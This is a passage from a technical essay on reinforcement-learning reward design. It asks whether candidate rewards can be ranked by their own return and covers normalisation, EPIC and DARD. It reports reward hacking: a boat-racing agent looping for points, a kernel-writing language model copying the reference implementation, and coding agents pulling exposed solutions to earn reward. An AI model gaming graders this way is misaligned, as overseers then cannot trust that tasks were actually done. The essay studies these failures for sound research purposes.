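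The best-known case after the bicycle is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The point of the game is to finish a race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing on the assumption that the score reflected finishing the race, so this agent would have counted as an excellent racer. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based.

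More recent cases come from training language models, where the reward is usually a test or an automatic grader instead of a shaping term for a robot. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied or called the existing reference implementation instead of writing its own. When a model can't write a correct kernel, these fakes are likely to be the only attempts that earn any reward. The training algorithm then reinforces them disproportionately because it normalises rewards, typically by subtracting the average of a batch of attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 attempts out of 16 earn a reward of 1, each gets a weight of 1, but if only one does, it gets a weight of 3.9. A designer whose policies all fail is in a similar situation, since only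 behaviour that avoids the task earns a reward. The remedies were a stronger starting model and a check that gave zero reward to any answer containing the reference library's functions.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in coding agents. In an early run on one set of tasks, agents recovered exposed solutions from places such as old copies of the source code in 12.33% of all attempts. Among attempts that earned a positive reward, the share was 42.84%, about three and a half times as high. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training reward of models that handle images and text with a separate "oracle" score for the intended task. In one setting with a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward rose throughout while the oracle score fell.

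All of these cases show that an agent can collect more and more of its reward without getting better at the task. But in these cases, nobody ranked several candidate rewards by their own return, picked the top one and checked how it did. The cases were also worth publishing because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the top-ranked candidate will fail this way.

### Ease depends on the learner

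Suppose two rewards are the same size but one is easier to earn. One gives 10 the first time the robot enters cell 1, and the other gives 10 the first time it enters cell 4. A robot that has learned only to step right and stop earns 10 from the first reward and nothing from the second. Halfway through training, the own-return ranking will therefore tend to favour the first reward, even though the task is to reach cell 4.

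SURVIVAL is the extreme case of an easy reward. A robot that stands still collects the full 10, and one that chooses at random between moving left, moving right and staying still collects about 9.4 on average, so there is almost nothing to learn. For most rewards, though, difficulty depends on the training algorithm.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this effect in a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues' 2009 experiments. The task score again counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. They write each reward function as four numbers, such as [−1, −0.5, 0, 1], which are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order.

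Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the rewards by the task score that the agents accumulated over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.11 means that the two rankings put about 55% of pairs in the same order, when a coin toss would give 50%. (The discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so the learning rate is the cleaner test of ease.)

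Changing the whole algorithm gave similar results. The comparison used 107 reward functions written by human experts and covered Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and was highest for PPO and A2C, which are closely related methods. With only 107 rewards, most of these values are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but strong agreement would have shown up.

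With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents reached an average task score of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes, while A2C agents reached 107. The DDQN agents avoided hunger for about 46 steps per episode, and the A2C agents for about one step every 47 episodes.

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit when it beats an alternative under the algorithms and settings that the designer tried but loses to it across a wider range. They watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for the same grid task in an hour. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that they had discarded at least one reward that did much better than their final choice when Booth and colleagues trained on both with a standard algorithm.

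One of these participants tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then settled on [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Ranking the two rewards by their own returns could easily favor the second. Under that reward, an agent that stays at the water and never eats gets 15 points on most steps, for more than 2,000 per episode. Under the first, no agent can collect more than 200 per episode.

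The study also suggests why competent people write rewards that favor loops. Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. One of them chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because the agent gets 0.3 for every step it is hungry but not thirsty, and that adds up. Most participants (83%) graded the conditions from best to worst in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

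Booth and colleagues ranked rewards by task score throughout, so their experiment doesn't test ranking rewards by their own return, and it covers only one small environment. But a reward's own return comes from the same kind of training run as a task score, so a high return may mean only that the reward suits the designer's algorithm, and another algorithm could reverse the ranking.

### How selection strengthens the bias

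Picking the candidate with the highest return under its own reward function favors rewards that are large, easy to earn or repeatable in a loop. The more candidates are compared, the more the winner's return will be inflated by these features.

Let $X$ be a candidate's own return now, and let $Y$ be the task return that its policy would reach after full training. (The present task returns can't serve as $Y$, because they are all zero.) Rescale both so that across all the candidates a designer might write, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A candidate with own return $x$ then has an expected task return of $rx$. If the designer draws $K$ candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest own return, the expected result is

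$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{winner}}] = r\, m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, as in the corridor, 1.77 for 16, as in one round of Eureka, and 2.49 for 96, as in the set of running rewards that Zhang and colleagues trained.

| Correlation $r$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 16$ | $K = 96$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
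| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.31 | −0.53 | −0.75 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the designer gains three tenths of what a ranking by $Y$ itself would give, but even with 96 candidates the winner is worse than the average candidate about one time in five. With a correlation of zero, picking a candidate at random would do just as well and save 95 training runs. With a correlation of −0.3, every extra candidate the designer trains lowers the expected result.

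Differences in size that are unrelated to merit pull $r$ towards zero. For example, if own returns would correlate at 0.6 with task returns when every candidate used the same scale, adding independent variation in size with twice their standard deviation lowers the correlation to $0.6/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.27. On average, four fifths of the winner's lead over the other candidates is then due to size. The normal model probably understates the effect, because rewards written in different units can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and then size alone may decide which candidate wins.

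Loops and survival bonuses can make $r$ negative, because the agent spends time on them instead of on the task. After full training, $r$ is −0.86 for the four corridor candidates, but that example was built to show the problem and isn't evidence about real rewards. A designer can't assume that $r$ will be comfortably positive for real rewards either. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

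One could measure $r$ by taking a large set of candidates, recording each one's own return early in training and its task return at the end, and correlating the two. None of the experiments described above reports this correlation, so the values in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

This bias is different from the optimiser's curse, which noise alone can cause. If a designer measures several policies imprecisely and picks the highest reading, that reading will on average be too high, because the choice favours readings with upward errors. For example, Booth and colleagues picked out the reward that did so much better with DDQN than with A2C because its gap was among the largest, then ran the comparison another 30 times. The intervals they report for the new runs are centred on about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by almost half, though it was still large and the order was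 the same. More measurement removes the optimiser's curse, and even without it the highest reading is usually a reasonable choice. The calculation with $r$ already assumes that the designer knows every own return exactly, so another million episodes with the CHECKPOINT robot would confirm that its own return is 15 without making it the right robot to choose.

### Showing the score to a generator

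The candidates discussed so far were all written before any were ranked. Eureka's language model, however, writes new candidates in response to the task scores of earlier ones. If every task score were zero and someone used each candidate's own return instead, the language model would be trying to raise a score that it could raise just by changing the reward function used to compute it.

In the corridor, better guidance can at most double half-trained PROGRESS's own return, from 2 to 4, and only if the robot learns to cross the remaining two cells. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises the return to 20 at once. Five such revisions raise it to 200,000 while the robot still stands in cell 2. Deleting penalties, adding a bonus for each step or rewarding something the robot already does would work nearly as well. These edits are easy because they raise the return even if the robot learns nothing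 new.

This can happen even if the language model isn't trying to cheat. If it only made random changes, some would make the rewards larger, and the selection step would keep those versions and pass them on as examples for the next round.

Limiting the reward per step would stop candidates from winning by multiplying their rewards, but not by making them easy to earn. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues uses an extreme case, a utility function $u'$ that gives the maximum value whatever the agent does. A designer with four handwritten candidates may never encounter anything like $u'$. But if a generator can write any function within the limits, and its only feedback is each candidate's return under its own reward, that feedback favors functions like $u'$.

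## What a reward's own return does tell

The case against own-return ranking has so far treated the candidates as arbitrary functions. In practice, a designer or a language model writes each one for the task, so it presumably rewards behavior that helps. A policy that has collected a lot of this reward should then be closer to completing the task than one that has collected little. This is the best argument for the ranking, and it is partly right.

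When every task return is zero, "further along" needs a finer measure. Write $q(\pi)$ for a policy's progress towards success, which in the corridor is the number of the cell where the robot finishes. (On most real tasks the designer can't measure $q$, or would simply rank by it.) Suppose there is a single increasing function $h$ such that

$$G_f(\pi) = h(q(\pi))$$

for every candidate $f$ and every policy $\pi$ that training on $f$ reaches. Then $S(f)$ is larger than $S(g)$ exactly when the policy trained on $f$ has made more progress, and the own-return ranking is correct. This requires two things:

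- Each candidate's return must rise with task return, or with progress towards it, over the policies that training actually reaches.
- Equal progress must earn equal return under every candidate, so all candidates must share one scale and one zero point.

SURVIVAL's return doesn't rise with progress, because it is 10 for every robot that misses the goal and 3 for one that walks straight there. CHECKPOINT's return does rise with progress at first, from 0 to 3, when the robot learns to step into cell 1 and stay there. The robot then learns to step back and enter the cell again, which raises its return to 15 but leaves it in cell 0 at the end. A designer who saw only the early part of training could easily conclude that CHECKPOINT's return was a good guide to progress.

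PROGRESS and DISTANCE both rise with every cell the robot advances. Robots that walk to cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and stay there earn 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under PROGRESS, and −40, −30, −21, −13 and −6 under DISTANCE. Both rewards give the same order for these five robots, but their scales and zero points differ. Even if the designer dropped SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT, ranking by own return would still place the PROGRESS robot in cell 2, with a return of 2, above the DISTANCE robot in cell 3, with a return of −13.

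### One formula with slightly different weights

Candidates come closest to meeting both conditions when they are versions of a single formula. Dierkes and colleagues search over rewards of the form $\alpha(r + f^w)$, where $r$ is the environment's original reward, $f^w$ is a sum of shaping terms with weights $w$, and $\alpha$ scales the total. The reward has four adjustable parameters in their lunar lander task and seven in their task with a table-wiping arm. Two candidates with the same $\alpha$ and similar weights therefore measure nearly the same thing in nearly the same units.

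If two rewards $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any step, and episodes last at most $T$ steps, then any policy's returns under $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon T$. So if $S(f)$ exceeds $S(g)$ by more than $\varepsilon T$, the policy trained on $f$ has a higher return than the policy trained on $g$ under both rewards.

For example, suppose one version of PROGRESS subtracts 0.10 for each move and another subtracts 0.12. If the first robot walks to cell 2 and the second to cell 3, their own returns are 1.80 and 2.64. The difference in weights can't explain the gap of 0.84, which is well above $\varepsilon T = 0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$, so the robot in cell 3 has done better under either version.

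The bound doesn't help if both versions reward the wrong thing. Two copies of CHECKPOINT that give 3 and 3.01 points per entry would both reward shuttling. The bound also stops being useful when the search changes $\alpha$, as Dierkes and colleagues' search did for two walking robots, because doubling $\alpha$ doubles every return. They select candidates by task score throughout, even though the candidates are unusually similar.

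### Following one reward through training

Differences in scale don't matter when the designer compares a reward only with its own earlier values. The reward curve shows whether training has changed anything and whether the learner has since got stuck. Plotting each reward term separately also shows which terms never change and which are much larger than the rest.

Ma and colleagues built this into Eureka under the name reward reflection. Each reward function must output its terms separately as well as their total. During training, the system records the value of every term and the task score, then puts a series of these readings into the language model's next prompt. The prompt advises the model to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose values barely change, and to rescale a term that is much larger than the others.

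In one example, a simulated humanoid was being trained to run as fast as possible, using a reward with a speed term and a posture term. Over ten readings, the speed term rose from 1.05 to 204.21, while the posture term stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. The language model noted that posture was having little effect. It changed the speed term from $e^{v}$ to $e^{v/5}$, where $v$ is the forward speed, flattened the posture term in a similar way and added a penalty for energy use. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

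A speed that had earned 204 points per step now earned about 2.9, so the improved reward's own return was almost certainly far lower than that of the version it replaced. The same numbers helped the model repair the reward, but ranking the two versions by them would have put the worse one first.

Ma and colleagues tested reward reflection by removing it, so that the language model saw only the task scores. On the nine tasks from the Isaac simulator, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%, and it fell more for robots with more joints and sensors. (The normalised score is 0 for a policy trained on the unshaped task measure and 1 for one trained on the human experts' reward.) Both versions selected rewards by task score, so the experiment shows that the readings from reward reflection help diagnose a reward, but it doesn't test them as a way to rank rewards. Most of these tasks have graded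 scores, such as speed or time without falling, so the result may not apply to a task where every score is zero.

More recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how the language model uses the readings. In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote an analysis of the task and the previous training run before revising a reward. Performance fell to 53.3% of the full system's, averaged over three tasks, when the written analyses were removed but the raw training figures stayed in the prompt.

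Wang and colleagues found that sending back metrics alone did much worse than sending them with a description of common failures, but using the same list of failures for every run recovered much of the difference. They also compared revising a reward with writing it once, giving the list in both cases. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

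Liu and colleagues also measure how well rewards meet the first condition, that a reward must rise with task return. Their system assembles rewards from reusable terms and correlates each term's curve with the curve of task performance, allowing for a delay between them. It also correlates the changes in the two curves, which is a stricter test because any two curves that drift upwards will correlate. The resulting score helps decide which terms go into the next reward and with what weight. However, calculating a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation of each curve, so the check fails when task return is zero throughout, which is when a designer would turn to a reward's own return.

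### Ease and accuracy

When own return climbs quickly, the reward is easy for the current policy to learn from, but it may still be wrong about the task. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study these two properties in language models. The reward there typically comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers. Its accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the same order as the true reward. Its reward variance for a prompt $x$ is

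$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

the spread of the scores $r(x,y)$ over the answers $y$ that the current policy $\pi$ tends to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are.

Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate a reward is, low variance makes policy-gradient training slow. This kind of training repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the average variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound tenfold. The corridor's task reward is an extreme case because it is perfectly accurate but has zero variance for a robot that never reaches cell 4.

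In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B against each of six reward models, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of data. The sixth was the true reward with the gaps between its scores shrunk, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

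| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in training reward | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These correlations cover one pass through the training prompts. They come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which models are compared. The squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did, but when training on an imperfect reward goes on long enough, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

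A second experiment comes close to directly testing ranking by own return. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four publicly available reward models, again on a common scale. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the increase didn't lead to a higher true reward. Ranking the four by how much their own reward rose would have put RM-Gemma-2B first, and differences in scale can't explain that result.

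The proofs extend to other reinforcement learning problems in which the policy uses the softmax function to turn action scores into probabilities, but the experiments cover only language models. The true reward in those experiments also varied. A designer who has seen only zeros from the true reward can tell from a candidate's own-return curve how easily the learner is improving on that candidate, but has no corresponding measure of the candidate's accuracy.

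### Reading own return and task return together

Own return is most useful next to the task return from the same run. Each can be rising or not, which gives four combinations.

| Own return | Task return | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue training and compare candidates by task return |
| Flat | Rising | Keep the candidate and find out what its reward is missing |
| Rising | Zero | Look at the behaviour before keeping or dropping the candidate |
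| Flat | Zero | Check for faults and try an easier version of the task |

"Rising" here means higher than at the start of the same run. A fixed threshold would bring back the problem of scale. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' rules flags a reward as possibly too weak when its mean is below 0.1 and success is below 10%. It would flag the half-trained DISTANCE robot, even though this robot has come further than any other and its return of −13 is a large improvement on the −40 for standing still.

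If the reward's own return and the task return are both rising, the designer no longer needs a substitute for the task score. The reward's own return may keep rising after task return has peaked, so the designer should also use task return to decide which version of the policy to save.

A flat own return can be harmless when the task return is rising, even though it looks like a sign of a broken reward. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to turn an object to a target orientation, using a reward for how closely the object matched the target. The average reward per step reached 0.31 by the second of ten readings and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. Over the same readings, the number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. This is probably because the simulator sets a new target whenever the hand reaches the old one, so a more skilful hand completes more targets without being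 closer to them on average. Dropping this reward for its flat curve would have been a mistake. The language model kept it and added a term for how fast the object was spinning, and the best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

A reward's own return is hardest to interpret when it rises while the task return is zero, as with the half-trained PROGRESS, DISTANCE and CHECKPOINT robots. Two of Ma and colleagues' runs with human-written rewards also started this way. In one, a pair of robot hands had to throw an object from one palm to the other, and in the other they had to pour from a kettle into a bucket. By the fourth reading, the thrown object was landing closer to its target and the fingers had moved closer to the handles of the kettle and the bucket, but neither run had recorded a success. The throwing run then began to succeed occasionally, while the kettle run's success rate stayed at or near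 zero to the end.

The separate terms hint at the difference. In the throwing run, the distance to the target was still shrinking at the fourth reading. In the kettle run, most of the improvement had come by the second reading, and the term for bringing the spout to the bucket hovered around zero throughout, so the hands had learned little except to reach for the handles. More training time was reasonable for the throwing run, but the kettle run needed a different balance of terms. The language model gave the spout term more weight and compressed the finger distances, and Ma and colleagues report that success rose from 0.11 to 0.91. (The logged run never exceeded 0.01, so the 0.11 must include other runs.) Two runs are too few to make this a rule, and a CHECKPOINT robot that is still learning to shuttle faster would also have a rising curve.

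If a reward's own return is flat and task return is zero, training for longer is seldom the best next step. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes four methods that never earned any reward on a graph task. Two of them ran for about five times as long as the others, but completed about the same number of training iterations because each took about five times as long. All four methods learned to solve a smaller version of the task, which the untrained model already solved about 20% of the time, and this ruled out a programming error.

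SURVIVAL also has a task return of zero and a nearly flat curve, but its curve is flat because even a robot that moves at random collects most of the available points. The designer can check this by comparing the curve with the highest return the reward allows, and should then replace the reward.

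## Whether normalisation repairs the ranking

Comparing SURVIVAL's return with the highest return that SURVIVAL allows is a first step towards normalising it. Normalising every candidate's own return would put them all on one scale, so multiplying a reward by 8 or adding 30 to its first step would no longer move it up the ranking. Several methods achieve this, but in the corridor nearly all of them still leave CHECKPOINT in first place or tied for it.

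### Range normalisation

The simplest method places a policy's return between the worst and the best that any policy could achieve under the same reward:

$$N_f(\pi) = \frac{G_f(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} G_f(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} G_f(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} G_f(\pi')}.$$

Normalisation gives the worst policy a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Multiplying $f$ by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and a shift that applies to every policy cancels, so neither changes the score. In the enlarged version of PROGRESS, the half-trained policy's return of 16 on a range from 0 to 32 gives 0.50, the same score as a return of 2 on a range from 0 to 4.

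| Candidate | Worst return | Best return | Half-trained return | Half-trained score | Fully trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| SURVIVAL | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| CHECKPOINT | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| DISTANCE | −40 | −6 | −13 | 0.79 | 1 |

Range normalisation repairs the comparison between PROGRESS and DISTANCE. Robots that stop in cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 under PROGRESS, and 0, 0.29, 0.56, 0.79 and 1 under DISTANCE. The two scales now almost coincide, and the DISTANCE robot in cell 3 ranks above the PROGRESS robot in cell 2, as it should. But the two useless rewards still rank highest. The formula sets each reward's lowest return to 0, whichever robot earned it, and SURVIVAL's lowest return, 3, belongs to the robot that walks straight to the goal.

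The score also depends on policies that nobody would use. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 10 to PROGRESS each time the robot tries to move left in cell 0. The half-trained robot never does this, so its return is still 2, and the best return is still 4. The worst return falls to −100, for a robot that pushes against the wall on all ten steps. The half-trained score rises from 0.50 to 102/104, or 0.98, although the robot's behaviour has not changed.

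The range of returns is a good unit for comparing policies under a single reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure how much return one policy loses compared with another, because a loss of 2 is large if the range is 4 but small if it is 400. The argument concerns losses under one reward that the designer cares about, so it doesn't imply that 0.79 of DISTANCE's range is worth more than 0.50 of PROGRESS's.

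### Why fully trained candidates tie

After full training all four candidates score 1, and any other four would too. Suppose a normalisation of $G_f(\pi)$ gives the best achievable return under every reward the same score, $b$. If $\pi^f$ is optimal under $f$, then $G_f(\pi^f)$ is the best achievable return under $f$, so $f$ scores $b$. All candidates whose policies are optimal under their own rewards therefore tie, however well or badly those policies perform the task.

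Before that point, range normalisation ranks the candidates by how well the algorithm has optimised them. The formula for a candidate's own policy can be rewritten as

$$N_f(\pi^f) = 1 - \frac{\max_{\pi} G_f(\pi) - G_f(\pi^f)}{\max_{\pi} G_f(\pi) - \min_{\pi} G_f(\pi)},$$

where the fraction is the share of $f$'s range that training has not yet collected. A candidate loses points only by being hard to optimise. So the method removes the advantage of large rewards and leaves the advantage of easy ones, and a reward that the robot can satisfy by standing still gets full marks from the first episode.

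When every task return is zero, a score of 1 counts against a candidate, because it shows that a policy can earn the maximum return under that reward and still fail the task. More training on that reward cannot raise the score. PROGRESS at 0.50 and DISTANCE at 0.79 might still reach the goal with more training. But a lower score isn't necessarily a good sign. A CHECKPOINT robot that has learned to enter cell 1 only twice scores 6/15, or 0.40, and more training will only make it shuttle more.

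Normalisation requires the designer to know the best and worst returns. In the corridor, these can be worked out by hand. On a real task, finding the best return means solving the learning problem that the algorithm failed to solve, and finding the worst means training another policy on $-f$. The designer could instead use the highest return seen in training as the best. If that return comes from the candidate's own final policy, the numerator equals the denominator and every candidate scores 1. If it comes from the best of several runs, the score measures how far the chosen run fell short of that run, which reflects the algorithm's consistency.

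Another shortcut is to read the limits on the return from the reward code. A step of PROGRESS gives between −1 and 1, so ten steps give between −10 and 10, and the half-trained robot scores 12/20, or 0.60. The same calculation gives 1 for SURVIVAL, 0.68 for DISTANCE and 0.50 for CHECKPOINT. This breaks the ties and puts CHECKPOINT last, but only because no robot can enter cell 1 on two steps in a row, which makes the limit of 30 unreachable. If CHECKPOINT gave 3 for every step that ended in cell 1, a robot could go there, stay, and collect all 30, so CHECKPOINT would score 1 despite being just as useless.

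### Subtracting a reference policy

A reference policy offers a more practical zero point than the worst possible policy. The designer picks a fixed policy $\pi_0$, such as standing still, runs it under each candidate reward, and computes how much better the trained policy does:

$$B_f(\pi^f) = G_f(\pi^f) - G_f(\pi_0).$$

Subtracting the return of $\pi_0$ removes any amount that every policy receives, including the shift from potential-based shaping. This requires no training, since $\pi_0$ doesn't learn. It doesn't correct for the reward's scale, so multiplying a reward by 8 still multiplies its score by 8.

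Standing still earns 0 under PROGRESS, 10 under SURVIVAL, 0 under CHECKPOINT and −40 under DISTANCE. Subtracting these from the half-trained returns leaves 2 for PROGRESS, 0 for SURVIVAL, 15 for CHECKPOINT and 27 for DISTANCE. SURVIVAL drops from second place to last because its robot learned nothing that earns more than standing still. DISTANCE rises from last to first, partly for the good reason that its robot walked to cell 3 and partly because DISTANCE assigns a reward on every step.

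To remove the units as well, the designer can divide by the largest possible gain over the reference:

$$Z_f(\pi^f) = \frac{G_f(\pi^f) - G_f(\pi_0)}{\max_\pi G_f(\pi) - G_f(\pi_0)}.$$

The formula gives 0.50 for PROGRESS, 1 for CHECKPOINT and 0.79 for DISTANCE. For SURVIVAL it gives 0/0, which is undefined but informative, because the denominator is zero only when the reference policy is already optimal. The formula also fixes the problem with the wall penalty. A robot that stands still never pushes against the wall, so the score for PROGRESS returns to 0.50.

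Ma and colleagues' normalised score for Eureka is a ratio of the same kind, and it compares policies fairly because its numerator and denominator are both task scores. Every number in $Z_f$ still comes from the reward $f$, and the optimum still maps to 1, so the tie result again applies to every candidate for which $Z_f$ is defined.

Dividing by the whole range of returns instead, from worst to best, avoids the undefined value and gives SURVIVAL a score of 0. It also breaks the tie after full training, when PROGRESS, SURVIVAL, CHECKPOINT and DISTANCE score 1, 0, 1 and 1. An optimal policy's score is now 1 minus the range-normalised score of the reference, so it depends only on where standing still falls in the candidate's range. Standing still earns the lowest return under CHECKPOINT, as it does under the two useful rewards, so all three score 1.

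The normalised score depends heavily on the choice of reference. A common baseline is a robot that chooses at random between left, right and staying. Averaged over many episodes, it earns 1.62 under PROGRESS, 9.36 under SURVIVAL, 6.25 under CHECKPOINT and −29.39 under DISTANCE. In a corridor this short, it reaches the goal by chance in 18% of episodes, which would not happen on a hard task. Because the random robot sometimes ends the episode early, it loses a little SURVIVAL reward, which makes the denominator positive and returns SURVIVAL's score to 1.

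| Score of the half-trained policy | PROGRESS | SURVIVAL | CHECKPOINT | DISTANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 2 | 10 | 15 | −13 |
| Range-normalised | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Gain over standing still | 2 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Same gain as a share of the largest possible | 0.50 | undefined | 1 | 0.79 |
| Share of the largest possible gain over acting at random | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

None of these references exposes CHECKPOINT, because shuttling earns more CHECKPOINT reward than standing still or wandering. A reference robot that shuttled between cells 0 and 1 would expose it. The scores would then be undefined for SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT, 0.50 for PROGRESS and 0.76 for DISTANCE, which is the first clean separation of the useless rewards from the useful ones. But the designer would have to think of shuttling beforehand and know that it is a failure, and could then reject CHECKPOINT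 without computing anything. A reference policy can catch only rewards that favour a failure the designer has already thought of.

### EPIC: comparing the rewards themselves

The normalisations described so far work on returns, so they need trained policies. Another approach standardises the reward functions and then measures the distance between them without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

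The first step removes potential-based shaping. It replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are two states drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose a designer shapes $R$ with a potential $\Phi$. Raising $\Phi(s)$ by 1 lowers $R(s,a,s')$ by 1, but it also lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. Raising $\Phi(s')$ adds $\gamma$ to the first term and takes $\gamma$ away from the second. The last term removes any constant. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

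The second step takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over that sample. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. Correlation doesn't depend on units, so this step removes scale.

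When the first step is applied to the corridor without discounting, it reduces PROGRESS to a canonical form of 0 on every transition, because each reward PROGRESS gives is pure potential-based shaping. Its correlation with anything is then undefined. PROGRESS guides the robot only because it omits the usual correction at the end of the episode, and Gleave and colleagues assume a discounted process that never ends. A designer could represent the end of the episode as a separate state, but one who didn't would discard one of the two useful candidates.

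Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze, in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions from data by four methods, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained policies on them. When the coverage distribution consisted of transitions from random actions, the two closest rewards had distances of 0.036 and 0.069, and their policies had true returns of −5.5 and −5.6. The other two rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

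They also built a reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions seldom reach that state, so Mirage's measured distance was only 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward. A policy trained on Mirage headed for that state and scored −30.4. When the coverage distribution mixed random transitions with an expert's, the distance rose to 0.397. CHECKPOINT-like loops pose the same danger on real tasks, because training can produce behaviour that a random sample is unlikely to contain.

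A theorem connects the distance to lost return. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are optimal for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ is large if the optimal policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution, and $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. A small EPIC distance from the true reward thus limits how much the designer can lose, but the bound can be loose.

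### DARD: leaving out impossible steps

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates rewards on steps that can't occur, such as a household robot's jump from one end of a room to the other. A handwritten reward gives a definite value for such a step, though perhaps one that nobody intended. A neural network trained on real movements may give almost any number.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the steps. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's second stage and changes the first to

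$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

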